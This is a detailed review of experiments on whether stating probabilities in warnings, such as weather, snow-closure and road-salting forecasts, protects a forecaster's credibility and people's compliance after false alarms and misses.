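People who might have to give a warning seem to expect this. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a seven-point scale, people who would have to warn publicly rated their likelihood of doing so at 4.56, compared with 5.25 for those who could warn anonymously. The public group was also much more worried about blame, at 4.12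 against 2.90. Fear of blame made people more hesitant to warn, but their average likelihood of warning was still above the midpoint of the scale.

Another study compared a storm that had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost identical. Participants feared more blame for warning about the unlikely storm, and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Caviola and colleagues attribute this to the low probability, because the warner would probably end up looking wrong. However, the unlikely storm was also a hundred times deadlier, and predicting 100 million deaths may sound alarmist at any probability. Their survey of 500 artificial intelligence researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences has the same problem. The researchers worried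 more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than of a likely but moderate one (3.56 versus 2.96), even though the survey presented both as equally important to prepare for.

In the study most directly relevant to premise 2, people judged someone who had warned of a danger that did not materialise. They considered the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had specified how likely the danger was. This is what we would expect if premise 2 were true, and comparing warnings with and without a stated likelihood is the right way to test it.

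The study leaves open whether the higher trust reflects a level effect or a slope effect. Caviola and colleagues conclude from it that warners should make clear both that they think a risk is unlikely and that they think it is worth addressing anyway, which is close to what the commenter wanted from the boy. Explaining that the risk is worth addressing may matter as much as stating its likelihood.

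### Judging a forecast by the event it names

Woods's villagers complain, "He said there was a wolf and there was not," but he had said there was a 5% chance of one. Real people do something similar, according to Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*. Yeung told 112 Americans about a student who had predicted the result of a football game between universities A and B, which B won. Half read that the student had given A a 70% chance of winning, and the other half read that the student had given B a 30% chance. The two predictions are equivalent because one team had to win.

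Of those who read the 70% version, 52% called the prediction wrong, compared with 21% of those who read the 30% version. On a nine-point accuracy scale, the 70% version scored 3.3 and the 30% version 4.9. The difference in accuracy ratings also appeared among students in Beijing, who read about a basketball game, and in a story about an election, with chances of 80% and 20%.

Participants evidently paid more attention to which team the student had named than to which side of 50% the number fell on. Many called the 70% prediction wrong, which fits a popular explanation for such results, that people read any forecast above 50% as "yes" and any forecast below it as "no". But if people had taken "B has a 30% chance" to mean that B would lose, they should also have called that prediction wrong when B won, and only about one in five did. In a further experiment, Yeung asked whether the prediction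 was right, and 55% of those who read the 30% version said that it was.

This is a problem for premise 2 because a warning has to name the danger. "A 20% chance of flooding" draws attention to a flood, so people who judge a forecast by the event it names may count a dry day against the forecaster, even though the forecast gave a dry day four times the probability of a flood. The forecaster could instead announce an 80% chance of no flooding, but few people would recognise that as a warning. Yeung's football and election stories do not show how large the effect would be after a real warning, because the less likely outcome occurred in all of them. When nothing follows a low-probability warning, the more likely outcome has occurred, and people may be more forgiving.

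People may also trust a low probability less from the start. The marketing researchers Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince compared forecasts such as a 70% and a 30% chance of a team winning. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015), people thought the forecaster with the higher number was more confident, thorough and trustworthy, and the forecast more accurate. *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), a press release about the research, quotes their suggestion that pundits and meteorologists build their reputations by highlighting their higher forecasts. A source that followed this advice by inflating its numbers would gain trust at first, but the arithmetic shows that its audience would have good reason to withdraw that trust after a few non-events.

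### Words and numbers

Forecasters who avoid numbers often use words such as "unlikely" or "likely". In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2018), the University College London psychologists Jenkins, Harris and Lark compared how well words and numbers protect a forecaster's credibility after a surprising outcome. They told 291 people about an erupting volcano. An expert described lava travelling 3.5 kilometres as "unlikely", as having a "20% likelihood", or as both, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone that far.

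The expert lost credibility in every version, most with the word alone ("unlikely"), less with the number added in brackets ("unlikely (20% likelihood)"), and least with the number alone ("20% likelihood"). Jenkins and colleagues then used stories about a flood and a forest fire, and the expert again lost more credibility with the word than with the number. A range such as 10–30% protected credibility as well as a single figure did.

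Stating a number reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. Every participant in the last of the three experiments saw a number or a range, and those who were less comfortable with mathematics still lowered their ratings by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale after the flood and 1.1 points after the fire.

Participants' decisions did not follow how credible they found the expert. After the lava had reached the city, they were more inclined to evacuate the next time the expert made the same forecast, and participants in the flood and fire experiments were willing to pay more for insurance. Whether the forecast used a word or a number made no consistent difference to these decisions. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, missed events also lowered trust but raised spending on protection.

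In these experiments, the expert played down an event that then happened, which is the opposite of a false alarm. The nearest equivalent to a false alarm is a "likely" event that fails to occur. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), the same three researchers tested both kinds of surprise. They found that numbers protected credibility better than words when the stated probability was low, but no better when a "likely" event failed to occur. This counts against premise 2, but "likely" already admits some doubt, so the result does not show how a number would compare with an announcement that the event is coming.

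The researchers explain this by whether a probability phrase points towards an event or away from it. "Unlikely" and "doubtful" point away from a flood, while "a small chance" points towards one, and people usually take numbers as pointing towards the event too. Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, tested this on 436 people, using phrases that stood for similar probabilities. When a probable event did not occur, the expert lost more credibility after calling it "a good chance" than after calling it "not entirely definite". When an improbable event did occur, the loss of credibility did not differ significantly between "doubtful" and "a small chance", perhaps because people are unsure which way "a small chance" points.

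In a journal article with the same main title, Jenkins and Harris (2020) extended the test to outcomes that were probable according to the forecast. Experts again seemed less credible and less correct when their wording pointed away from what happened. A forecaster who warns of a small chance of flooding before a dry day is in the same position, because the wording points towards a flood even though the forecast implies that one is unlikely.

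Two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, compared how people judged a financial adviser who stated a chance in words with one who gave a number. The adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had about a 20% chance (25% in the larger experiment), and participants imagined that they had not bought it. The adviser who gave the number kept more credibility if the stock rose, but the one who said "unlikely" got more credit if it didn't. For high probabilities, using a word or a number made no difference.

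In the smaller experiment, the outcome greatly affected the adviser's credibility except when the adviser had given a low number. The larger experiment suggests this was because participants found it hard to tell what an adviser who gave a low number was recommending, so they had little to praise or blame. Credibility in that experiment depended mainly on whether the adviser seemed to have given a clear recommendation and whether it turned out well. Once the researchers had taken this into account, the numerical accuracy of the forecast made no further difference, so participants were probably not reasoning that a single outcome reveals little about a 20% forecast.

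A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of flooding may escape blame if no flood comes, because nobody felt told to do anything. If the forecaster also advises people to leave their homes, that advice is clear, and those who follow it can blame the forecaster if they left for nothing.

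## Trust and decisions as forecast errors accumulate

Most of the experiments on words and numbers asked people to judge a forecaster after a single outcome, but real audiences see many. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues at the University of Washington have tested for a slope effect over long series of forecasts, first with a computer game about salting icy roads and later with one about closing schools for snow.

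### The road-salting task

Joslyn's group adapted the salting game from Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, whose *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* used a method from experimental economics. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) used the game to study forecast errors. The details and figures below come from LeClerc's dissertation.

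Each player manages a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. A turn represents one winter night and has five steps:

1. The player reads a forecast of the night's lowest temperature.
2. The player rates how much they trust the forecast to help them decide, from 1 ("very little") to 5 ("very much").
3. The player either pays $1,000 to salt the roads or leaves them unsalted. If the temperature falls to 32°F or below on unsalted roads, the company pays a $6,000 penalty.
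4. The player estimates the night's lowest temperature.
5. The screen shows the actual temperature, and the next night begins.

The game lasted 120 nights, divided into four months of 30, and players gave a general trust rating at the end of each month. The budget was virtual, but players earned a real dollar for every $1,000 they had left beyond what salting every night would have left them. The cost-loss threshold was 16.7%, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

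The 304 students who took part all saw a single forecast temperature, such as 35°F. A control group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of the following:

- the chance of freezing as a percentage ("20% chance");
- the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this");
- advice to salt or not to salt, which a program based on the 17% threshold without revealing the chance.

Everyone had 60 nights with fairly accurate forecasts and 60 with much less accurate ones. LeClerc took 60 real forecasts from two cities in Washington State and drew each "actual" temperature at random from a bell curve centred on the forecast. For the less accurate nights, LeClerc doubled the width of every curve, which doubled the average error from 3.26°F to 6.53°F and left the forecast temperatures unchanged.

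A wider curve also makes freezing more likely when the forecast is above 32°F. For example, a 10% chance of freezing became a 26% chance. LeClerc updated the stated probabilities to match, so they remained roughly calibrated. In the less accurate half of the game, the chance was never below 26%, and the best policy was to salt every night. Students who saw only a temperature could learn this only from experience.

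### Decisions and trust when the errors doubled

The table shows decision quality and trust for the roughly 150 students who had the accurate forecasts first. The middle columns show how much higher the expected cost of their choices was than that of the best choices, on average per night.

| Forecast included | Extra cost, smaller errors | Extra cost, larger errors | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
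| Percentage chance | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |
| Advice only | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |

Students who saw a percentage or a frequency made better decisions than the control group, and their decisions deteriorated less as the errors grew. The extra cost rose by $264 a night with percentages and $231 with frequencies, compared with $382 for the control group. The difference in how much decisions deteriorated was statistically significant.

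LeClerc looked at 22 forecasts for which salting was the right choice in both halves of the game. As the errors grew, students who were given percentages or frequencies went from salting on 64% of these nights to 72%, while the other students went from 63% to 58%. This difference need not have anything to do with trust. The first group could see that the chance of freezing had gone up, and anyone who used that information would have decided better, even after losing as much confidence in the forecaster as everyone else. The numbers did not improve every decision, though. When the chance of freezing was only 17–23%, students who saw the numbers salted less often than the others.

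LeClerc's averages imply that trust across the four groups fell from 2.86 to about 2.0 when the forecast errors doubled. Trust was significantly higher with percentages or frequencies than in the control group. The difference for percentages was 0.44 points, about half the loss from doubling the errors. LeClerc had predicted that probabilities would also slow the loss of trust as errors grew, but the analysis found no significant interaction between format and error, meaning the trust gap between the groups did not reliably widen as the forecasts got worse.

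With only 150 people in four groups, the study could still have missed a small slope effect. Trust in the control group was also near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall, so any protection from probabilities would have been harder to detect.

Later descriptions of the experiment go further than these statistics support. In the study's discussion, LeClerc writes that uncertainty estimates weakened the damage that errors did to performance and trust, calling them a sort of "insulation against distrust". Burgeno (2022), in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, writes that the estimates significantly reduced the negative impact of inaccuracy on trust. Burgeno's evidence is that people who saw probabilities reported higher trust, which a level effect would also produce.

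The word "attenuate" in the title of the 2012 article fairly describes the results for decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) had worded their findings more carefully in a conference abstract, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reporting that larger errors made people reluctant to act, that probabilities weakened this reluctance, and that acknowledging uncertainty increased trust. *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, which describes an experiment modelled on the salting game, likewise reports only that probabilities improved decisions and increased trust.

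### When the bad forecasts came first

Another 134 students received the inaccurate forecasts in the first half of the game. The forecast format made no significant difference to their trust or decisions. This was already true in the opening months, when they had no earlier errors to judge the forecaster by. In those months, poor choices cost students with percentages $452 a night and the control group $453.

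After the bad start, students also trusted the accurate forecasts less and made worse decisions with them. They rated their trust at 2.36, compared with 2.86 among students who had seen accurate forecasts first, and their decisions had an extra cost of $169 a night, compared with $111. Their trust did partly recover, rising from 2.02 to 2.36 when the forecasts improved, so LeClerc's conclusion that lost trust could not be regained is too strong. Boredom or a shrinking budget may explain part of the remaining gap, because these students saw the accurate forecasts in the second half of a long game. LeClerc had already left the final month out of these comparisons because many players had run out of virtual money by then.

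The higher trust in the table therefore depended on a good start. The experiment provides no evidence that a service can repair a poor reputation by adding percentages to its warnings. The level effect is also less certain, because about half the students did not show it.

### A test with real snow forecasts

In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) found a small slope effect on trust. They had preregistered the prediction, which makes the result more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards.

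In their experiment, 398 students advised schools on whether to close because of snow. In each of 130 trials, they saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall. They were to recommend closing if they expected six inches or more. Students lost two points for closing and six for staying open in heavy snow, so closing was the better choice when the chance of heavy snow was above 33%. Half the students saw only the forecast number of inches, and the other half also saw the chance of six inches or more. After learning how much snow had fallen, students rated their trust in that week's forecasts from one to six.

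The forecasts and snowfall were slightly altered from those of a real storm that struck the eastern United States on 9 February 2017. The errors therefore varied naturally, from zero to ten inches, and averaged about two. Across all trials, trust averaged 3.99 with probabilities and 3.82 without, a smaller advantage than in the salting game.

Burgeno and Joslyn express the effect of errors as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when something else changes. Each extra inch of error multiplied the odds of a lower trust rating by 1.17 for students who weren't given probabilities and by 1.13 for students who were. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.037).

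To see the practical size of this effect in percentages, suppose that half of all ratings count as "low" after a perfectly accurate forecast without a probability. Burgeno and Joslyn's estimates then imply the following shares of low ratings.

| Error in the forecast | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 46% |
| 2 inches | 58% | 52% |
| 5 inches | 69% | 61% |
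| 10 inches | 83% | 74% |

The gap between the formats grows from about four percentage points to more than eight, as it should if probabilities weaken the effect of forecast errors. But an error of five inches still increases the share of low ratings by 15 points among people who see probabilities, compared with 19 points among people who don't. On these figures, the probabilities prevent about a fifth of the increase.

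The protection Burgeno and Joslyn found is against a single large error, whereas a cry-wolf effect builds up over many warnings. They told students that each week concerned a different school district, to encourage them to treat the trials separately, and related each rating to the error in that week's forecast. The salting game let a poor record build up over weeks, and LeClerc found no significant slope effect in it.

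Most of the errors in the snow experiment were not false alarms. The Tuesday forecast and the actual snowfall fell on opposite sides of the six-inch line in only 19% of trials, and some of those were misses. If the forecast is nine inches and seven fall, the forecast was wrong but the school was still right to close. People may react differently to an error that made them close a school unnecessarily. LeClerc varied the false alarm ratio in a separate salting experiment, which is closer to the situation in the cry-wolf fable.

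The probabilities also helped students decide when to close. With them, the odds of closing were about 44 times as high when closing was the better choice as when it wasn't, compared with about 23 times as high without them. The average gain was small, at about 0.06 points per decision.

### Changing a forecast before the event

Forecasters sometimes make an error worse by delaying its correction. On a Wednesday in October 2016, they warned western Washington State that historic, destructive winds would arrive on Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm had become less likely, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. According to Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, the forecasters had been trying to preserve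 trust by staying consistent.

Burgeno and Joslyn tested this reasoning in three experiments with an earlier version of the school-closure game. Changing a forecast between Monday and Tuesday reduced trust, but being wrong reduced it more. In the first experiment, students gave an average rating of 3.25 to forecasts that changed and proved right, and 2.96 to forecasts that stayed the same and proved wrong. The second experiment had a similar result, but in the third the difference was not statistically significant.

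In the later experiment with real forecasts, changes to the forecast slightly increased trust, and more so when students saw probabilities. That may not apply when a forecaster lowers the chance of a storm. Most of the changes were upward, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the revised forecast had predicted, so the change was in the right direction. A forecaster who lowers the chance of a storm from 60% to 20% would at least not have Wednesday's warning still in force on a quiet Saturday, but neither version of the game tested how people would judge that change.

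### Probabilities that did not match the outcomes

The main evidence from Joslyn's group on whether calibration (premise 4) matters comes from the first of the three 2020 experiments. Half of the 363 students saw probabilities that were unrelated to the outcomes. The stated chance of heavy snow ranged from 30% to 60%, but heavy snow fell half the time at every stated probability.

The probabilities neither raised trust nor reduced the damage from errors. In a master's thesis on the same experiment, *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency On User Trust*, Burgeno (2019) suggested that this may have been because the forecasts were not reliable. For the 2023 experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn therefore adjusted the real data so that the stated probabilities matched how often heavy snow fell. When the Tuesday forecast gave a chance of about 20%, for instance, heavy snow fell in exactly two trials out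 of ten. In the original data, heavy snow had fallen every time the forecasters gave it a chance of between 65% and 94%, so their high probabilities had been too low.

Students in the 2020 experiment would have struggled to notice that the stated chances were meaningless, because there were only 16 main trials. The stated chances averaged 45%, so each of the four levels probably came up about four times. In that case, a student would have seen heavy snow after two of the four forecasts that gave it a 30% chance. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, heavy snow would follow at least two of four such forecasts about 35% of the time.

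Other differences between the experiments could explain the null result just as well. The 2020 game was much shorter, its errors never exceeded two inches, and its probabilities covered a narrow range. The probabilities were also useless for decisions, because the chance of heavy snow was always 50% and closing was always the better choice. The experiment may also have been too small to detect the effect. Even in 2023, with 398 students and 130 trials each, the overall effect of probabilities on trust was only just significant. A proper test would give some people calibrated probabilities and others uncalibrated ones, in otherwise identical games that last long enough for people to notice the difference.

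In the salting game, trust fell when LeClerc doubled the errors, even though the probabilities remained calibrated. This may have been reasonable, because students were asked how much they trusted the forecast to help them decide. Forecasts that range from 26% to 51% distinguish dangerous nights from safe ones less well than forecasts that range from 10% to 51%, so students could have found them less helpful without thinking the probabilities were wrong.

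### Why probabilities might raise trust

Burgeno and Joslyn offer two explanations for the higher trust. An error may seem "less wrong" if the forecast stated its uncertainty, as LeClerc expected. Such a forecast may also seem more honest from the start, because people already know that forecasts are uncertain. The salting game provides evidence that they know this. Of the students in the control group who described a temperature rule for salting, most set their limit above freezing, and the most common limit was 34°F. They were allowing for error even though nobody had told them how large it might be.

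Only the "less wrong" explanation is a version of premise 2, and it predicts that probabilities will help most after a bad error. If probabilities work by making the forecast seem honest, they should help about equally whether it proves right or wrong, and the advantage should appear before anyone knows the outcome.

The results from the salting game fit the honesty explanation better, since the trust gap did not reliably widen with the errors. The snow experiment's results are mixed. The advantage of probabilities grew with the size of the error and was not statistically significant when the forecast was exactly right, which supports the "less wrong" explanation. However, students had also rated their trust on Tuesday, before they knew how much snow would fall. Probabilities reduced the odds of a lower rating by 35% then, and by 20% after the outcome. If probabilities mainly helped by softening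 the reaction to errors, their advantage should have been larger once the errors were known. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true figures could be the same, but they are not evidence that the advantage grew after the outcome.

A third possibility is that people gave forecasts with percentages higher trust ratings because they found them more useful, without thinking the forecaster more honest or less wrong. Both games asked how much people trusted the forecast to help them make a decision, and a percentage helps someone who has to decide whether to pay $1,000 for salt.

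Joslyn's group deliberately measured performance-based trust and did not ask about the forecaster's motives. Honesty is mainly a matter of relational trust, so the experiments could not directly test whether it explains why probabilities raise trust. Researchers could separate honesty, correctness and usefulness by asking people to rate a forecast on each before and after every outcome. They could also include a probability that has no bearing on the decision. If it still raised trust, usefulness could not be the whole explanation.

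## Probabilities compared with fewer alarms and with plain advice

A weather service that wants people to keep heeding its warnings could wait until it is more certain before it warns, so that fewer warnings are false. It could also keep telling people what to do and explain how it arrives at the advice. Experiments have compared both approaches with stating probabilities.

### Raising the warning threshold

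Roulston and Smith worked out when it pays to issue fewer warnings. The cost-loss rule says to warn whenever the probability exceeds C/L, but it assumes that everybody acts on every warning. If only a share q of people do, a warning at probability p leads to an average cost of:

**qC + (1 − q)pL**

The first term is what people who comply spend on protection, and the second is the expected loss of people who don't. If q doesn't depend on how often the forecaster warns, the best threshold is still C/L. But if people comply more when fewer warnings are false, a higher threshold can lower the total cost, even though more events then happen without a warning.

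In the simplest version of the model, the percentage of people who comply equals the probability at which warnings go out, so 20% comply if the threshold is 20%, and 60% comply if it is 60%. Every probability from 0 to 100% comes up equally often. The table applies the model to protection that costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $5,000.

| Warning threshold | Compliance | False alarm ratio | Events missed | Average cost per day |
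|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 40% | 4% | $900 |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 4% | $2,180 |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 36% | $1,780 |
| No warnings | – | – | 100% | $2,500 |

On these assumptions, the best threshold is 60%, three times the threshold given by the cost-loss rule. It saves $400 a day, less than a third of the $1,280 a day lost through poor compliance. If protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. Poor compliance might justify that threshold, which looks far too high under the cost-loss rule.

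The assumption that compliance equals the threshold is arbitrary, so Roulston and Smith also tried a more flexible one, in which compliance is the threshold raised to a power λ. A higher λ means that people tolerate false alarms less. At a threshold of 20%, about 72% of people comply if λ is 0.2, and fewer than 1% if λ is 3. They also allowed for cases where high probabilities are rare, as they are for severe weather.

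A higher threshold helped most when protection was very cheap, people were only slightly intolerant of false alarms and high probabilities were common. In the best case, it more than halved the average cost. It saved less than 5% when events were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, which is where the cry-wolf effect is most worrying. Such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can hardly ever make about rare events.

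A service would also need to know how much compliance it gains by avoiding a false alarm, and Roulston and Smith call this relationship poorly understood. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, show that it affects the best warning threshold. They simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community whose trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a miss. The best threshold was higher when a false alarm damaged trust eight times as much as a miss than when the ratio was reversed. The difference grew as the forecasts became more accurate.

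A service could ask people which errors they would rather put up with, but their answers may not be useful. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), 207 people, mostly students, each received $25 before a ball was drawn. They would lose $20 if the ball was black, unless they had paid $5 for protection. They stated the most they would pay for a hint about the colour, knowing how often the hint would wrongly indicate a black ball and how often it would miss one.

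If there is a 10% chance of a black ball, a rise in the false alarm rate should matter three times as much as an equal rise in the miss rate. Raising the false alarm rate by ten percentage points wastes $5 on an extra tenth of the white balls, which make up 90% of draws, so it costs an average of 45 cents per draw. Raising the miss rate by ten points costs $15 more on an extra tenth of the black balls, or 15 cents per draw. If black and white are equally likely, the averages are 25 cents for false alarms and 75 cents for misses.

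Participants reduced their offers for hints by about the same amount for false alarms as for misses, whatever the chance of a black ball. When asked how they had decided whether to buy protection, about a third mentioned only how many unreliable sources there were, or whether there were any. When black balls were unlikely, participants overpaid by an average of 61 cents for hints that gave false alarms but never missed.

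Ugarov and colleagues suggest that people may choose an oversensitive alarm and then learn to ignore it. They cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where 11 workers died in a blowout in 2010. The rig's general alarm was off so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m.

After the Joplin disaster, the US National Weather Service in effect raised its threshold for issuing tornado warnings, and it then missed many more tornadoes. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that it also began issuing markedly shorter warnings in 2012. Shorter warnings leave less time for a tornado to occur before they expire, so the threshold was not the only change. The warning records do not measure whether more people took shelter.

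### A direct comparison on icy roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared a higher threshold with a stated probability in another version of the road-salting game. The details below come from LeClerc's dissertation. Advice alone seemed likely to do badly, because students in the earlier game had followed it for an average of only three nights before abandoning it.

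This time 388 students played for 60 nights. LeClerc analysed 354 of them, after excluding those whose temperature estimates were far out of line and those who had salted every night. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A control group saw only a forecast temperature. Everyone else also received advice from a computer, which recommended salting once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half the students in each of these groups also saw the chance of freezing.

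The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The last column of the table shows what a student who followed all the advice would have spent, including penalties.

| Trigger for advice to salt | Warnings | False alarms | Misses | False alarm ratio | Cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | $60,000 |
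| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | $70,000 |

Salting every night would have cost $60,000, so advice with a 30% trigger did no better than always salting, and advice with a 40% trigger did worse.

LeClerc and Joslyn compared a baseline group, which had a 20% trigger and saw no probability, with two other groups. One had the same trigger but also saw the probability. The other had a 30% trigger and saw no probability.

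| | 20% trigger | 20% trigger and probability | 30% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per night compared with the best choices | $130 | $71 | $113 |
| Compliance score | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Trust (1 to 6) | 2.42 | 2.83 | 2.69 |

A compliance score of 1.11 means students acted in line with the advice 11% more often than the control group, which had not seen it. Adding the probability significantly improved decisions and compliance, but the increase in trust was marginally significant (p = 0.09). Raising the trigger to 30% did not significantly change decisions, compliance or trust.

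Stating the probability improved decisions clearly more than raising the trigger did. Trust rose by 0.41 points with the probability and by 0.27 with the higher trigger, but a difference this small could easily arise by chance in groups of about 40 students.

The test of a higher trigger was also limited. Raising it from 20% to 30% lowered the false alarm ratio by only four points, whereas under Roulston and Smith's simplest model, the threshold for these costs should be 60%. LeClerc could not have tested that, because the chance of freezing never exceeded 51%. However, the results with the 40% trigger give little reason to think that a larger change would have worked. Students who received advice based on that trigger, without a probability, had a compliance score of 0.99, so the advice had no overall effect on how often they acted in line with it. They were right not to rely on it, because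 following it strictly would have cost an extra $218 a night, and they kept their extra cost to $122.

Higher compliance does not necessarily mean that students believed the advice more. With a 20% trigger the advice was always the best choice, so anyone who used the probability well would appear to comply. Students who saw probabilities alongside the poor advice from the 40% trigger decided almost as well as those with the 20% trigger, at an extra cost of $77 a night. Their compliance score was only 1.00, so they were evidently getting much of their information from the probability. No group saw the probability without advice, so the experiment cannot show how much the advice added.

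### Trust as false alarms increased

A press release on the research, reprinted as InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), says that people are more likely to trust and comply with warnings that include a probability. The article's abstract claims improvements only in compliance and decisions. The claim about trust has some support. Across all four triggers, students who saw probabilities gave an average trust rating of 2.74, compared with 2.49 for those who saw advice alone, a statistically significant difference. But this is only a difference in average trust, and it doesn't show that probabilities reduced the effect of false alarms on trust.

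The table shows students' monthly trust ratings by number of false alarms, along with their nightly ratings for the nights when they followed the advice.

| Trigger | False alarms | Monthly, advice only | Monthly, with probability | Nightly, advice only | Nightly, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 3.05 | 3.35 |
| 30% | 18 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 2.85 | 3.19 |
| 20% | 29 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3.08 |
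| 10% | 38 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 2.70 | 3.06 |

Monthly trust was 0.28 points lower in the groups with the most false alarms than in those with the fewest when people received advice alone, and 0.56 points lower with probabilities. This is the opposite of a slope effect. The probabilities made almost no difference to trust in the groups with the most false alarms, where protection would have mattered most. But the nightly ratings fell by 0.35 points with advice alone and 0.29 with probabilities, which would be a very slight slope effect.

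LeClerc reports no significant interaction between the format and the number of false alarms in their effect on trust. Individual ratings varied so much that chance could easily explain why monthly trust fell further with probabilities. The experiment therefore doesn't show that probabilities either worsen or reduce the cry-wolf effect.

The false alarm ratio also covered a narrow range, from 53% to 68%, so even the worst group's warnings had a better record than American tornado warnings. The number of false alarms varied much more, from 8 to 38, and students who kept count would have noticed that. But as false alarms rose, misses fell from 11 to none, which may have offset some of the lost trust. Any experiment that changes only the threshold has this problem. To isolate the effect of false alarms, an experimenter would have to add them without changing the number of misses.

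LeClerc thought the experiment was the first to produce a false alarm effect on weather decisions under controlled conditions, but Sawada and colleagues cite it among studies that cast doubt on the cry-wolf effect. The results give both readings some support, because monthly trust rose significantly as false alarms decreased, but a modest reduction in false alarms had no detectable benefit.

### Numbers and advice over 100 rounds

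Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared probabilities with advice in a game that did not mention weather. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or took the risk. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of them and 75 for the rest, and students earned a dollar for every 1,000 tokens. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Within each half, one group of 30 saw the probability, another saw advice to pay or to take the risk, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

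A student who knows only that the chance of a loss averages 50% should always pay if protection costs 25 and never pay if it costs 75. Bolton and Katok call this the "status quo" action and its opposite the "siren" action. A forecast is useful when it shows that the siren action would be better in a particular round. The table shows how often students took each action when it was the better choice.

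| Better choice | No forecast | Advice | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual action: pay 25 | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Usual action: risk it rather than pay 75 | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Departure: risk it rather than pay 25 | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| Departure: pay 75 | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |

Students who saw advice were better at sticking to the usual action when it was right, but those who saw probabilities were much better at departing from it when it was wrong. Students who saw both did nearly as well as the better group in every row.

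The last row most resembles a disaster warning, because it concerns people who have to pay for protection that they usually do without. Of these people, 88% protected themselves when given probabilities, compared with only 62% when given advice. But at 75 tokens, protection was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%, and people who see a probability that high, such as 85%, need little persuading. Where the threshold was 25%, as in the first row, more people protected themselves when given advice than when given probabilities. Most severe weather warnings are issued at probabilities well below 75%, so the last row probably overstates the advantage of giving probabilities.

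### The effect of each error

Bolton and Katok then examined how students' choices changed as forecasts turned out wrong. They counted a stated probability as wrong if the choice it favoured turned out worse, as when an 80% chance of loss was followed by no loss. The computer drew each outcome separately for each student, so the number of errors a student saw depended largely on luck. This makes the results more convincing than a comparison between places with good and bad warning records.

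Errors made students less willing to follow forecasts that favoured departing from the usual action. In the main analysis, each additional error reduced the estimated odds of following such a forecast by about 9% for students who saw only advice, and by about 5% for students who saw a probability. If 80% of students would otherwise follow the forecast, ten more errors would reduce that to about 61% with advice alone, and to about 70% with a probability.

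This is a slope effect, and the clearest evidence so far that probabilities reduce the damage done by each error. It comes from students' decisions with money at stake, whereas Burgeno and Joslyn's snow experiment relied on trust ratings. In a more detailed version of the analysis, however, the extra damage from errors under advice alone was more than a third smaller and only just statistically significant.

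Most of the errors were also misses, rather than false alarms like those in the fable. Bolton and Katok's figures suggest that the stated probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If so, a student whose protection cost 75 tokens would have seen about 28 misses and only three false alarms in 100 rounds. In the supposed cry-wolf effect, these students grew more reluctant to pay for protection after a series of losses the forecasts had not predicted.

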